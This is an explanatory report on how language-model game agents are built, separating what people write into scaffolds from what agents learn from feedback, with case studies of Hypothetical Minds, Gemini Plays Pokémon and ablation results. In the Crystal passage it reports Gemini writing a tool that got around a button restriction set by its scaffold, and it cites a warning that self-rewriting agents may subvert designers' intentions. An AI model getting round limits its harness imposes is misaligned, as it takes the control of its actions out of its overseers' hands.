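# Replacing hand-written scaffolding and game rules in language-model agents with structure learned from feedback

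## What a language-model agent is made of and who writes each part

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other code carries them out in an environment such as a board game, a web browser or a software project. The model by itself only turns text into more text, keeps nothing between calls, and cannot move a chess piece or open a file. Developers therefore write prompts, memory stores, parsers and control code around it, usually for one environment. Researchers are increasingly trying to have agents learn part of this material from the results of their own actions. Judging these attempts requires knowing what the parts are and whether each came from a person, the model's training or the agent's experience.

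The scaffold is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: prompts, tools, memory, modules and control code. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness", and usage is unsettled enough that Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the code that executes it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) drop that distinction in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* because the running code keeps rebuilding the prompt and the list of tools.

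### One turn of a chess game

Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle where language models play games against each other, gives its chess players very little scaffolding, and its developers have published the prompts. One example in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes from late in a game, with Black to move and White's lone king facing a king, a rook and a pawn.

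The game program holds this position as data. Code converts it into a line of Forsyth-Edwards Notation, which describes the board row by row with a letter for each piece, and adds the list of moves played so far. Both go into a fixed template, along with the colour the model is playing and instructions to play its strongest move, reason step by step, and finish with "Final Answer: X". The model writes its reasoning and then an answer. In this position the best answer is "Rh5", rook to h5. A parser extracts the move from the text, corrects small notation errors such as a missing check symbol, and passes it to the game program. The program confirms that the move is legal, moves the rook and detects checkmate. If the game had continued, White would have replied and the cycle would have repeated from the new position.

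Suppose the model had answered with king to g2, which is illegal because that square is next to White's king. The scaffold would add a single line to the prompt stating that the move was not legal and asking for another, without giving a reason or listing the legal moves. The model gets three retries, and a fourth bad answer loses the game.

A rule description is text or code that a person writes to tell the agent how an environment works and what counts as winning. The chess agent's prompt doesn't explain how the pieces move, because chess appears in the model's training data. The prompt for Werewolf, an eight-player game of hidden roles on the same platform, opens with the rules, the player's secret role and the team's objective. Other environments, such as the small games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, come with no instructions. A model's knowledge of the rules from training can also be incomplete.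 Among the models that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested in early 2026, the two Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five. The weaker models made most of their illegal moves later in the game, where memorised openings no longer helped.

The chess scaffold in *LLM CHESS* (2025) lets the model ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. If the model submits an illegal move, the error message repeats the move and the position. A programmer wrote the code that finds the legal moves, so a good score here is weaker evidence that the model knows the rules than a good score in Game Arena.

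Larger agents run the same cycle with more components. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex share a loop that builds the context, calls the model, determines whether the output is a final answer or a tool request, and collects any tool result. They then check whether the accumulated text exceeds a set limit.

### What the environment sends back

Environment feedback is whatever the environment returns after an action: the next observation, an error or illegal-move signal, a reward, a win or a loss. These signals differ in how much information they give. A lost chess game is an exact signal, but it arrives after dozens of moves and doesn't identify the move that caused the loss. An illegal-move signal arrives immediately and concerns a single move, though in Game Arena the model has to work out why the move was illegal.

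*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) writes feedback as a function $r = R(s, a, g)$ of the state $s$, the action $a$ and the goal $g$, where $r$ can be a number or text. The survey also counts signals from inside the agent as feedback, such as the model's confidence in its own answer or the verdict of a second model. These internal signals are useful, but they can be wrong in the same way as the agent, and they do not count as environment feedback in this report.

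People design the feedback as well as the prompt. In ordinary poker, players who fold keep their cards hidden, but Game Arena shows both players' private cards after every hand because its designers wanted models to adapt to their opponents faster. Anyone comparing how well two agents learn from play would need to know about this change, which the strategy instructions don't mention.

### The usual modules

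A module is a part of the scaffold with one function. Surveys divide the scaffold into slightly different modules. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists perception, memory, reasoning and action, while *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds a profile that states the agent's role. Five modules cover most game-playing agents.

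| Module | Function | In Game Arena's chess agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns the state of the environment into something the model can read | The board notation and move list, in formats that people chose |
| Memory | Keeps information between calls and brings it back when needed | The move list of the current game |
| Planning | Works out a course of action before acting | One line that asks for step-by-step reasoning |
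| Reflection | Draws lessons from what has happened | None |
| Action | Turns the model's text into a move the environment accepts | The answer format, the parser and the retry limit |

Designers add other modules when a game requires them. For example, the agent Hypothetical Minds has a module that guesses what other players are trying to do.

The same component name can refer to very different mechanisms. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, point out that a "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the current prompt or a library of executable skills. A "planner" may be a text generator or a program that walks through a graph. They suggest asking what information a component uses, what triggers it, what it changes, what persists afterwards, and whether the outcome alters its later behaviour. The last question matters most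 for learning, because an agent learns nothing from stored logs that never affect its later decisions.

### Where the modules came from

The idea of building an agent from a memory, a decision loop and a set of actions is much older than language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces it to production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's textbook example from 1972 is a thermostat that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Psychologists and AI researchers later built cognitive architectures around such rules. Soar, one of the best known, has a working memory for the present situation and separate long-term memories for rules, facts and past episodes. In each cycle it matches its rules against working memory, ranks the possible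 actions and carries out the best one. It can also write new rules for itself.

These earlier architectures were designed to be general, but they too relied on hand-written knowledge, which was not general. Sumers and colleagues give the need for many pre-specified rules as one reason the architectures became less popular. A language model removes much of that work because it has learned from text a vast number of loose rules about what tends to follow what. Three systems from 2022 and 2023 then set the pattern for today's agents, each dividing the work differently between people and the model.

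*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let a model reason between actions by enlarging its set of actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language. An action from $L$, called a "thought", has no effect on the environment but joins the context that the model reads at the next step. People wrote the example runs in the prompt, including the thoughts. With only one or two such examples, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced performance on such tasks to the close resemblance between the examples and the test tasks, and found that trivial rewording of the examples could disrupt it. If that is right, much of the model's apparent reasoning was task knowledge that people had written into the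 prompt.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added learning from failure. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model call turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson, which goes into the prompt for the next try. Over repeated trials, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while the version without lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials. Both versions retried the same tasks, so the result shows recovery from mistakes but not whether the lessons would help on new tasks. A person wrote the rule that triggers reflection when the agent has repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or has taken more than 30 actions.

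Generative Agents supplied the fullest memory. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each starting from a paragraph of description that a person had written. Every character keeps a running record of its experiences in plain language, periodically condenses it into broader conclusions, and makes plans from both. The record soon outgrows the prompt, so the scaffold has to choose what to bring back. Wang and colleagues express this kind of retrieval as picking the memory $m$ that maximises

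$$\alpha\, s^{rec}(q,m) + \beta\, s^{rel}(q,m) + \gamma\, s^{imp}(m)$$

where $q$ is the current query, the three scores stand for recency, relevance and importance, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are their weights. The agent's experience supplies the memories. A designer decided that these three scores should govern which of them come back.

Park and colleagues place their work in the tradition of Newell and Soar. Many other modern agents resemble that earlier work without a documented link to it, and Fan and Lan attribute much of the resemblance to independent convergence on similar solutions.

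### Two meanings of a human in the loop

Designers seldom get a scaffold right on the first attempt. In human-in-the-loop scaffolding, a person designs the scaffold, watches the agent fail and revises it. Game Arena's poker prompt shows signs of this process. Its developers consulted professional players, who helped frame the objective and the recommended style of play. The final prompt also demands a strategic justification, which models in pilot runs often left out unless the prompt required it. The developer of Gemini Plays Pokémon, a public run of a Google model through a Pokémon game, also revised the scaffold during the run.

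The phrase "human in the loop" more often refers to a person who approves actions while the agent runs. Gertler and colleagues treat this as a separate component, the permission model. Their example is a research agent that may search and read web pages freely but must ask its user before it signs in to a site or uploads a file. Such approval limits what the agent may do but doesn't change its design. An agent may have to ask permission for every action even if software wrote its scaffold, or may act without supervision even if a person spent months tuning its scaffold by hand.

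### Contents, structure and weights

An agent can learn at several levels, which people often conflate when they call agents "self-improving". For example, suppose an agent plays a text game in which it must fetch a key from a dark cellar before a lamp burns out. Its memory module contains only the note "the cellar is dark". After another failure, it replaces the note with "the lamp lasts 20 moves, so find the cellar door before lighting it". The agent has learned better module contents, meaning the prompt text, stored facts, skills or code in a module.

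A second agent has no memory, so it begins every attempt from the same prompt and lights the lamp too early each time. A better note can't help because the agent has nowhere to keep it. Suppose a procedure that reviews the failed attempts now rewrites the control code so that the agent records a lesson after each failure and reads it before the next try. That procedure has learned module structure, meaning which modules exist and how information passes between them. It is harder to tell from feedback whether a change in structure helped. A better note can raise the score on the next attempt, but a new memory starts out empty and can't raise the score until the agent has stored something useful in it.

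The notation of Gao and colleagues makes the levels explicit. They describe an agent system as

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

where $\Gamma$ is the architecture, that is, the order and connections of the steps. For each step $i$, $\psi_i$ is the language model, $C_i$ the context (prompts and memory) and $W_i$ the available tools. Learning is any function $f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$ that takes the current agent, a record $\tau$ of what it did and the feedback $r$, and returns a changed agent. The first cellar agent changed only $C_i$. The second needed a change to $\Gamma$. By this measure Reflexion learns contents alone, since Shinn and colleagues fixed the actor, the evaluator and the memory in advance.

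In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that learned new procedures for its own learning or decision-making. They warned that an agent that rewrites its own code can easily introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions. In 2026, Gertler and colleagues reported that leading coding agents write parts of their own scaffolds.

All of this can happen around a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed while the scaffold changes. The alternative is to train the weights, which changes $\psi_i$. Some methods, such as LoRA, leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, but this still counts as weight training because the network itself behaves differently. Storing a lesson as text is quick, takes little computation, and leaves a record that a person can read. However, the text takes up room in the prompt at every later call,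 which is why Reflexion usually keeps no more than three lessons. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that training takes a lot of computation at the outset but adds none when the agent runs afterwards.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with both frozen and trained models on a question-answering task. With frozen 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM, ReAct did worst of the four prompting methods they compared. They then trained both models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the frozen 62-billion-parameter model with any of the four prompting methods. The cycle of thought, action and observation did not change, so the whole gain came from training the weights.

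Scaffold and weights are harder to separate in current products because developers now train models together with particular scaffolds, as Gertler and colleagues observe. A model that stays frozen throughout an experiment may therefore already be adapted to the prompts and tools used in it. Similarly, an agent that does well with very little scaffolding may owe part of its success to much more extensive scaffolding used during training.

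## Listing what people supplied to an agent

An inventory of an agent lists its parts and where each one came from. Without one, a reader can easily credit the agent with learning something its prompt already contained. Papers rarely give the whole list in one place. The main text usually describes the modules, while the rules, tips and constants are in appendices and code.

Hypothetical Minds and Gemini Plays Pokémon are good agents to practice on. Hypothetical Minds has a fixed scaffold, and its designers published the main prompts. The developer of Gemini Plays Pokémon kept changing its scaffold, so the list for that agent also has to include what he changed and when.

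### How Hypothetical Minds works

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an agent for games in which a player does well by working out what the other players are doing. They tested it in four environments from Melting Pot, a benchmark of small multiplayer grid worlds. The four environments have 30 scenarios in total, and in each one bots with hidden strategies control the other players.

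| Environment | What the players do | Scenarios | Where Hypothetical Minds scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors Repeated | Two players collect yellow, purple or blue resources (rock, paper or scissors) and then duel | 9 | All 9 |
| Running With Scissors Arena | The same game with eight players | 8 | 6 |
| Collaborative Cooking Asymmetric | Two cooks on separate sides of a kitchen make and deliver tomato soup | 3 | All 3 |
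| Prisoner's Dilemma Repeated | Two players collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection and then compare them | 10 | 2 (5 among language-model agents) |

Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with ReAct, Reflexion, a variant called PlanReAct that writes a high-level plan before acting, and two reinforcement-learning systems, PPO and OPRE, trained for at least 100 million steps. Against a bot that always plays paper, Hypothetical Minds averaged a reward of 59.6, compared with 13.2 for the next best agent. Some of its other leads are within the noise of five episodes per scenario, such as 23.2 against PlanReAct's 21.1 when the opponent always counters the agent's previous move. OPRE won most of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently, and note that a fixed strategy can do well in this game without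 identifying the opponent.

The agent's turn starts with code that converts the game image into text. The code cuts the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and compares each one with reference patches that people labelled by hand, with details such as the direction a player faces and the colour of its hat. The memory module stores where and at which step the agent saw each object, and how every duel went. After a duel, the Theory of Mind module (named after the psychological term for reasoning about other people's beliefs and aims) has the model write a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next choice and pick a counter. In the Subgoal module, the model turns this choice into calls to functions such as `move_to` and `fire_at`. An action planner written in ordinary code then finds a path with the A* search algorithm and produces the steps and turns.

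A duel pays according to the mix of resources that each player holds:

$$r = v^\top A\, w, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -10 & 10\\ 10 & 0 & -10\\ -10 & 10 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $v$ and $w$ are the shares of yellow, purple and blue in the agent's and the opponent's inventories. If the agent holds three yellow, one purple and one blue, so that $v = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, and the opponent holds one yellow, five purple and one blue, the agent's reward is about −2.29. The agent never sees the opponent's inventory, so the model must infer from its own inventory and the reward that the opponent played paper. Cross and colleagues put the matrix, the formula and several solved examples, including this one, into the prompts. Without them, the model would have to learn how inventories determine rewards before it could check any hypothesis about an opponent.

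### Scoring a hypothesis

Each hypothesis has a value $V$ that measures how well it has predicted the opponent. It starts at 0, according to the Subgoal module's prompt. After each duel, the code sets $r$ to +1 if the hypothesis predicted the opponent's choice and to −1 if it did not, and then updates the value:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V), \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

For example, if the hypothesis is "this opponent always plays paper", four correct predictions in a row raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. The fourth puts the value above the threshold of 0.7, so the agent treats the hypothesis as validated, plans with it and stops generating alternatives. If the fifth prediction is wrong, the value falls to $0.76 + 0.3 \times (-1 - 0.76) \approx 0.23$. The agent then needs three more correct predictions (0.46, 0.62, 0.74) to validate the hypothesis again.

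With these constants, a single wrong prediction always cancels the validation, however long the record of success, because a value can never rise above 1 and an error at 1 would bring it down to 0.4. This isn't stated in the prompts. Cancelling after one error makes more sense against opponents who switch strategy for good than against one who occasionally makes a random move, as one of the Prisoner's Dilemma bots does. Cross and colleagues chose the threshold in advance by studying how the update rule behaves. When they varied the threshold and the learning rate with a different model, Llama 3, the agent stayed above chance at every setting they tried. A person had to choose these numbers, but the exact choice probably matters little in this game.

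The learning itself clearly helps. In the two-player rock-paper-scissors game, rewards were near zero or negative while the agent gathered information and became strongly positive once it validated a hypothesis. Ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, support this. Splitting the reasoning into separate model calls worked better than using a single call. Adding the scores improved results further, with average rewards above 10 in every scenario. GPT-4 also did much better than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 in the same scaffold.

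Another version kept the scoring and refinement of hypotheses but dropped the prompts about the opponent's strategy. It did well against adaptive opponents but struggled against fixed ones. Against a bot that always played rock, it produced generic advice about flexibility and unpredictability. This suggests that the hand-written prompts helped, but this version also scored its hypotheses by reward instead of by prediction, so the difference may not be due to the prompts alone. None of the ablations removed the rule description, and the rival language-model agents used the same prompts, so we can't estimate from the published results how much the rules helped.

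### What its designers wrote and what it learned

The prompts in the appendix contain three kinds of material, often in the same paragraph. One kind is rules, such as the payoff matrix. The cooking prompt gives the whole recipe: put three tomatoes in a pot, fetch a dish when the soup is ready, fill it, and deliver it for a reward of 20. It also states that a cook can't take a tomato while holding a dish.

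The agent also gets advice on how to play well. It should collect at least five resources of one colour to commit strongly to a strategy, and look for a duel once it has picked up four to six. The eight-player prompt also includes advice against waiting in the centre of the map for an opponent. A designer could have learned this by watching the agent, and an agent could in principle learn it from its rewards.

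Finally, the prompts include facts about the opponents. As Cross and colleagues stress, they don't tell the agent which strategy the bot in each scenario is using, but they do narrow the possibilities considerably. They state that opponents will almost always collect only one type of resource before a duel and that an opponent may be a simple algorithm that doesn't adapt, and they suggest checking whether it plays the same thing every time. The sample answer describes an opponent who always plays scissors. In four of the nine two-player scenarios the opponent does stick to one choice for the whole episode, and in one of them that choice is scissors. The agent still has to find out which choice it is, and it also beat opponents that change strategy. But given these hints, its results are weaker evidence that it could come up with the idea of a fixed strategy unaided.

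During an episode, the agent learns only its hypotheses about other players, their values, and a record of objects and duels. The rules, modules, subgoal functions, pathfinding and constants stay fixed, as does the feature of the opponent's behaviour that the agent tries to predict. In the rock-paper-scissors games, this feature is the resource that the opponent held most of. In the cooking game, hand-written code sorts the partner's behaviour into a short list of actions, such as picking up a tomato or delivering soup.

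The choice of feature limits what the agent can discover. One bot in the two-player game tries to spy on the agent's inventory and counter it, so the ideal response is to collect one resource as a bluff and then switch. A hypothesis about which resource the bot will hold next is of little use for working out a bluff, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge they didn't design the module for this opponent. The agent still averaged 12.9 because the bot turned out to be bad at spying, but this was its lowest score of the nine scenarios.

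Cross and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that people have to set up the scaffold and the prompts, and that the prompt must include each game's rules because the agent can't learn them from the environment. They propose that future agents learn both the scaffold and the rules from environment feedback.

### Gemini Plays Pokémon

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built Gemini Plays Pokémon as a public stream. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later described the full series of runs. Gemini models finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a fan-made version of Yellow on hard mode in August, and Crystal in November. People watched the stream and rewrote the prompt and the built-in tools by hand, which makes the project a clear case of human-in-the-loop scaffolding.

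The developer's About page for Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025) describes the scaffold for Blue. On every turn, code took a screenshot, drew a grid over it and added data from the emulator's memory, such as the player's position and team. A text map filled in as the agent explored. Three more instances of Gemini had narrower jobs:

- Pathfinder planned routes through mazes by reasoning alone.
- Boulder Puzzle Strategist solved the rock-pushing puzzles in a cave called Victory Road.
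- Guidance Gemini criticised the agent's play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next.

About every 100 actions, a summary replaced the older messages. Zhang said this was to save tokens, but the interval could also affect how well the agent plays. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's observation that when the context grew far beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

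Viewers asked whether Zhang's interventions amounted to cheating. He replied that he had improved the agent's general reasoning during the first run and had given no walkthroughs, except for telling Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get an item called the Lift Key. The Boulder Puzzle Strategist arguably supplied more. Its prompt could be useful without containing any solutions, because Zhang knew that the boulder puzzles were a problem and had already decided that they needed a specialist and what kind of reasoning it should use. In effect, he had learned from the environment's feedback in the agent's place.

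Zhang started the second Blue run from scratch, with the agent's memory wiped, and planned to intervene only if a system limitation left the agent completely stuck. The run kept the improvements he had made during the first one, but an inventory of the second run alone would list no human revisions.

The list also matters when people compare agents. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared the Gemini stream with a similar one for Anthropic's Claude and found that Gemini received more detailed text labels and a text map. These help because both models read Pokémon screens poorly. But Claude had an automatic navigation tool that Gemini lacked, according to Zhang.

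From Yellow onward, Zhang replaced the hand-written specialists with general tools. The model could create helpers with their own prompts (`define_agent`), write and run programs (`run_code`), and keep notes in a notepad. It used these tools to build its own pathfinders and battle planners. One helper, which chose moves in battle, went through 14 structurally different versions while the agent tried to beat the Elite Four, the series of battles near the end of the game. The final versions passed decisions to a set of named checks. The model also changed its own action interface. In Crystal, the scaffold did not allow the complex button sequences needed to rename a Pokémon, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a tool, `press_sequence`, that got around the restriction, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*.

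Karten and colleagues list recurring failures that a person still had to repair between runs, including tool calls with missing parameters and assumptions that the agent never checked. One puzzle in Crystal took days because the agent had skipped a conversation containing the hint it needed. These repairs belong in the inventory even though, by then, the model wrote most of the helpers.

### The checklist

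The same eight items cover both agents. "Prompts" here means advice, examples and output formats, since rules and goals have their own rows.

| Item | What to look for | Hypothetical Minds | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Any statement or code that describes how the environment works | Payoff matrix, soup recipe, limits on what a cook can carry | The Lift Key hint |
| Goals | Objectives, subgoals and extra rewards | Maximise reward; +1 or −1 for each prediction | Finish the game; a critic that suggests next steps |
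| Observation encoding | Labels, maps, hidden data, altered graphics | Hand-labelled image patches, lists of coordinates | Grid overlay, emulator data, text map, a patch that updates the game's graphics |
| Action interface | Available functions, required formats, error messages | `move_to`, `fire_at`, `interact`, `wait` | Button presses; later, tools for writing code and creating helpers |
| Modules | Which ones exist and what triggers them | Memory, Theory of Mind, Subgoal, action planner | Three specialists in Blue; mostly the model's own helpers later |
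| Prompts | Advice, solved examples, sample answers | When to duel; a sample hypothesis about scissors | Specialists' prompts in Blue; many by the model later |
| Constants | Thresholds, intervals, limits | 0.3, ±1, 0.7; five older hypotheses kept under test | Criticism every 25 turns, summaries about every 100 actions |
| Human revisions | Changes made after seeing results | Choice of text format for the map; a reflection module for cooking | Changes during the first Blue run, repairs between runs, removal of the specialists |

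It helps to record who supplied each entry, when, and whether it would have to change for another game. Hypothetical Minds allows a direct check on the last question because Cross and colleagues moved it between environments. They kept the update rule and the overall sequence of hypothesis, prediction and plan, but wrote new rules for each game. The cooking game also needed new predicted features, new action functions and a module that reflects on failed plans, without which the agent could repeat actions that had no effect. To enter a new game without human help, an agent would need to learn the parts that had to change.

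### Hard cases

According to Gitpedia's *Continual harness*, the code repository for Karten and colleagues' paper includes a hand-built Pokémon scaffold with a damage calculator and a chart of which Pokémon types are strong against which others. Both belong in the first row, even though they look like tools, because they contain the game's battle rules.

**Interfaces described as minimal.** Karten and colleagues start with a much smaller scaffold for an agent that revises itself. It supplies screenshots, buttons, a generic prompt and a text map drawn from the emulator's memory. The map has separate symbols for walls, walkable ground, characters and interactive objects, so the agent doesn't have to discover which tiles block its way. The main text describes the map as information that a human player could read off the screen. According to the appendix, it also includes a small margin of tiles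 just outside the screen. This help is modest, but even this "minimal" interface includes some observation encoding supplied by people.

**Knowledge in the weights.** Guidance Gemini's suggestions came from what the model had learned about Pokémon in training, and Zhang warned that they were often wrong. He supplied the critic and its schedule, but he did not write the advice and the agent did not learn it by playing, so it needs its own label, "from training". The same issue is less visible in Hypothetical Minds, where Cross and colleagues count the model's background knowledge as part of what makes some hypotheses more likely than others before there is any evidence.

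This label becomes more important as scaffolds shrink. Anthropic reported that its model Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal scaffold based on screenshots, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The list of what people supplied to such an agent may be nearly empty, but that doesn't show that the agent learned the game from feedback, because a model can train on plenty of text about Pokémon.

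Changing the game is one way to separate the two. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) includes fan-made games that keep the engine, controls and screen format of the originals but change the world and the story. Pokémon Prism, for example, takes place mainly in a new region, adds two types of Pokémon that Crystal doesn't have, and lets the player directly control a Pokémon to eat through dirt that blocks a passage. Memorised routes from Crystal would be of little use there, though general knowledge of how Pokémon games work would still help. The fan-made games are also public, so a model may have read about them.

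**A general tool such as a code interpreter** contains no facts about Pokémon and would work equally well in another game. List it under the action interface as something a person supplied, and count the programs the model writes with it as the agent's own module contents. Two agents with similar pathfinders can therefore have different inventories. People wrote the pathfinder in Hypothetical Minds, while Gemini wrote its own in the later Pokémon runs, using search algorithms it knew from training and fixing its mistakes during play. The entry should also record what the interpreter can access, because an agent that can open the game's source code can look up the rules instead of learning them from the results of its actions.

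People also supply the conventions for calling a tool, and these can matter a lot. During the Yellow run, Gemini wrote a tool to select a destination in a travel menu. The scaffold would run this kind of tool only if the agent's list of buttons contained the word "tool". Gemini put "Down" there instead, so the scaffold ignored the tool and pressed Down. Gemini treated the tool as working and sent the same instruction 842 times, in a loop that lasted 1,003 turns and about three and a half hours. The loop ended only when the cursor had passed every city on the list and Gemini concluded that its destination, the Power Plant, wasn't there. An error message, like the one Game Arena returns after an illegal chess move, might have ended the loop much sooner. The inventory should therefore record which mistakes the interface reports, as well as which actions it accepts.

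## Measuring how much of a score comes from the scaffold

An inventory shows what people supplied to an agent, but some of those parts may have little effect on its score. To measure one part's effect, researchers keep the model fixed, change only that part and rerun the agent on the same games. The difference between the two scores is the part's contribution, if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

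Many comparisons don't isolate the scaffold's effect. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model behind Gemini Plays Pokémon, the first run through Pokémon Blue took 813 hours while Joel Zhang was still revising the scaffold. The second took 406.5 hours with the finished scaffold left unchanged. But the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each setup was run only once. The scaffold probably helped, but we can't tell from these two times how much of the saving came from it.

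### Switching modules on and off

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test on four puzzle games. The games are Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Candy Crush (swapping sweets to line up matches), 2048 (sliding numbered tiles together) and Tetris.

The perception module reads the layout from the game's program and lists it as text, such as "Box at (2,3)". It can also draw grid lines and labels on the screenshot. The memory module keeps recent states and actions, and prompts the model to judge its last move by comparing the current state with earlier ones. The experiment never switches the third module, reasoning, on or off by itself, so it doesn't measure that module's effect.

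Ten models played with and without the scaffold, in most cases three times per game. The average gain was 217.5 points in Candy Crush, 17.8 in 2048, 5.6 in Tetris and 2.0 in Sokoban. All four gains are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gains in 2048 and Tetris are only narrowly so (p = 0.042 and 0.049) and would not be significant after correcting for four tests.

Six of the models also played with one module at a time. These rows show the main patterns:

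| Game and model | Neither module | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Tetris, o4-mini | 15.0 | 14.7 | 38.0 | 25.3 |
| Candy Crush, o4-mini | 110.7 | 202.3 | 32.0 | 487.3 |

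In Sokoban, o4-mini's whole gain came from perception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o scored zero in every condition. An exact list of positions helps a model that can already plan a sequence of pushes, but it doesn't supply the planning.

In 2048, random moves score 100.4. Without the modules, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored far lower, a kind of failure that Zhang and colleagues attribute to models repeating invalid moves. Memory alone raised the three to between 98 and 107, about the level of random play. These three models account for more than four fifths of the total gain across the ten models, while models that already played well, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, gained nothing. Memory stopped the weak models from getting stuck, but there is little sign that it improved any model's strategy.

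The Candy Crush row shows that the effects of modules don't simply add up. For o4-mini, memory alone raised the score by 92 points and perception alone lowered it by 79, yet the two together raised it by 377. Memory's measured contribution is therefore 92 points when it is added to the bare model, but 455 when it is removed from the full scaffold, so a report of a module's contribution needs to state which other modules were present. The scores are also noisy, with only three runs per condition and a standard deviation of 198 on the full scaffold's score of 487.3.

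The published table has one clear error. It lists GPT-4o's Tetris score with both modules as 106.7, which is its score in the game 2048. The main results give the Tetris score as 14.0.

Prompt wording also affects scores. Zhang and colleagues found that even carefully written prompts could shift results by more than one standard deviation, and they used an automatic optimiser to reduce this variation. If each condition in a comparison has its own prompt, part of the difference in scores may come from the wording.

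### Pokémon with less help

Pokémon has produced the most contradictory evidence on how much scaffolding a model needs. In *GameBoyWorlds*, frontier models without hand-made scaffolds failed at simple tasks in Pokémon-like games. The paper attributes the success of published playthroughs to scaffolds that read the game's memory and simplify perception and pathfinding. The paper's own tests support this explanation, since an agent with hand-made perception helpers did much better. The paper concludes that even frontier models can't play through games like Pokémon without human-made scaffolds.

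The explanation fits Gemini Plays Pokémon, whose scaffold took map data from the emulator, but not some later runs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a "vision-only harness", and Anthropic reported the same of Fable 5. These runs show that a strong model can finish at least one Pokémon game without data from the game's memory. "Vision-only" describes only the observations, so the prompt could still contain advice and the scaffold could still manage the agent's notes.

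Whether an agent finishes a game is also a poor measure of how well it played. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many frames models needed to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Opus 5 needed roughly four times the human record of about 40,435 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol seven times and Grok 4.6 nearly twelve times. A test that recorded only success would rate these three models as equal. A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled soon after the start.

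As models have improved, they have evidently needed less scaffolding to play Pokémon. Knowledge of Pokémon from training may partly explain this, so a cleaner test needs games that are absent from every model's training data.

### What ARC-AGI-3 withholds

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games made by an in-house studio. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition.

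On each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell, although most games allow only some of these. Nothing moves until the agent acts. The agent knows which actions are available but has to find out what they do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

The system prompt at launch had five sentences. It began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest covered how to reply and what would carry over to the next turn. In the checklist from the previous section, the row for rules would be empty and the row for goals would contain only "win".

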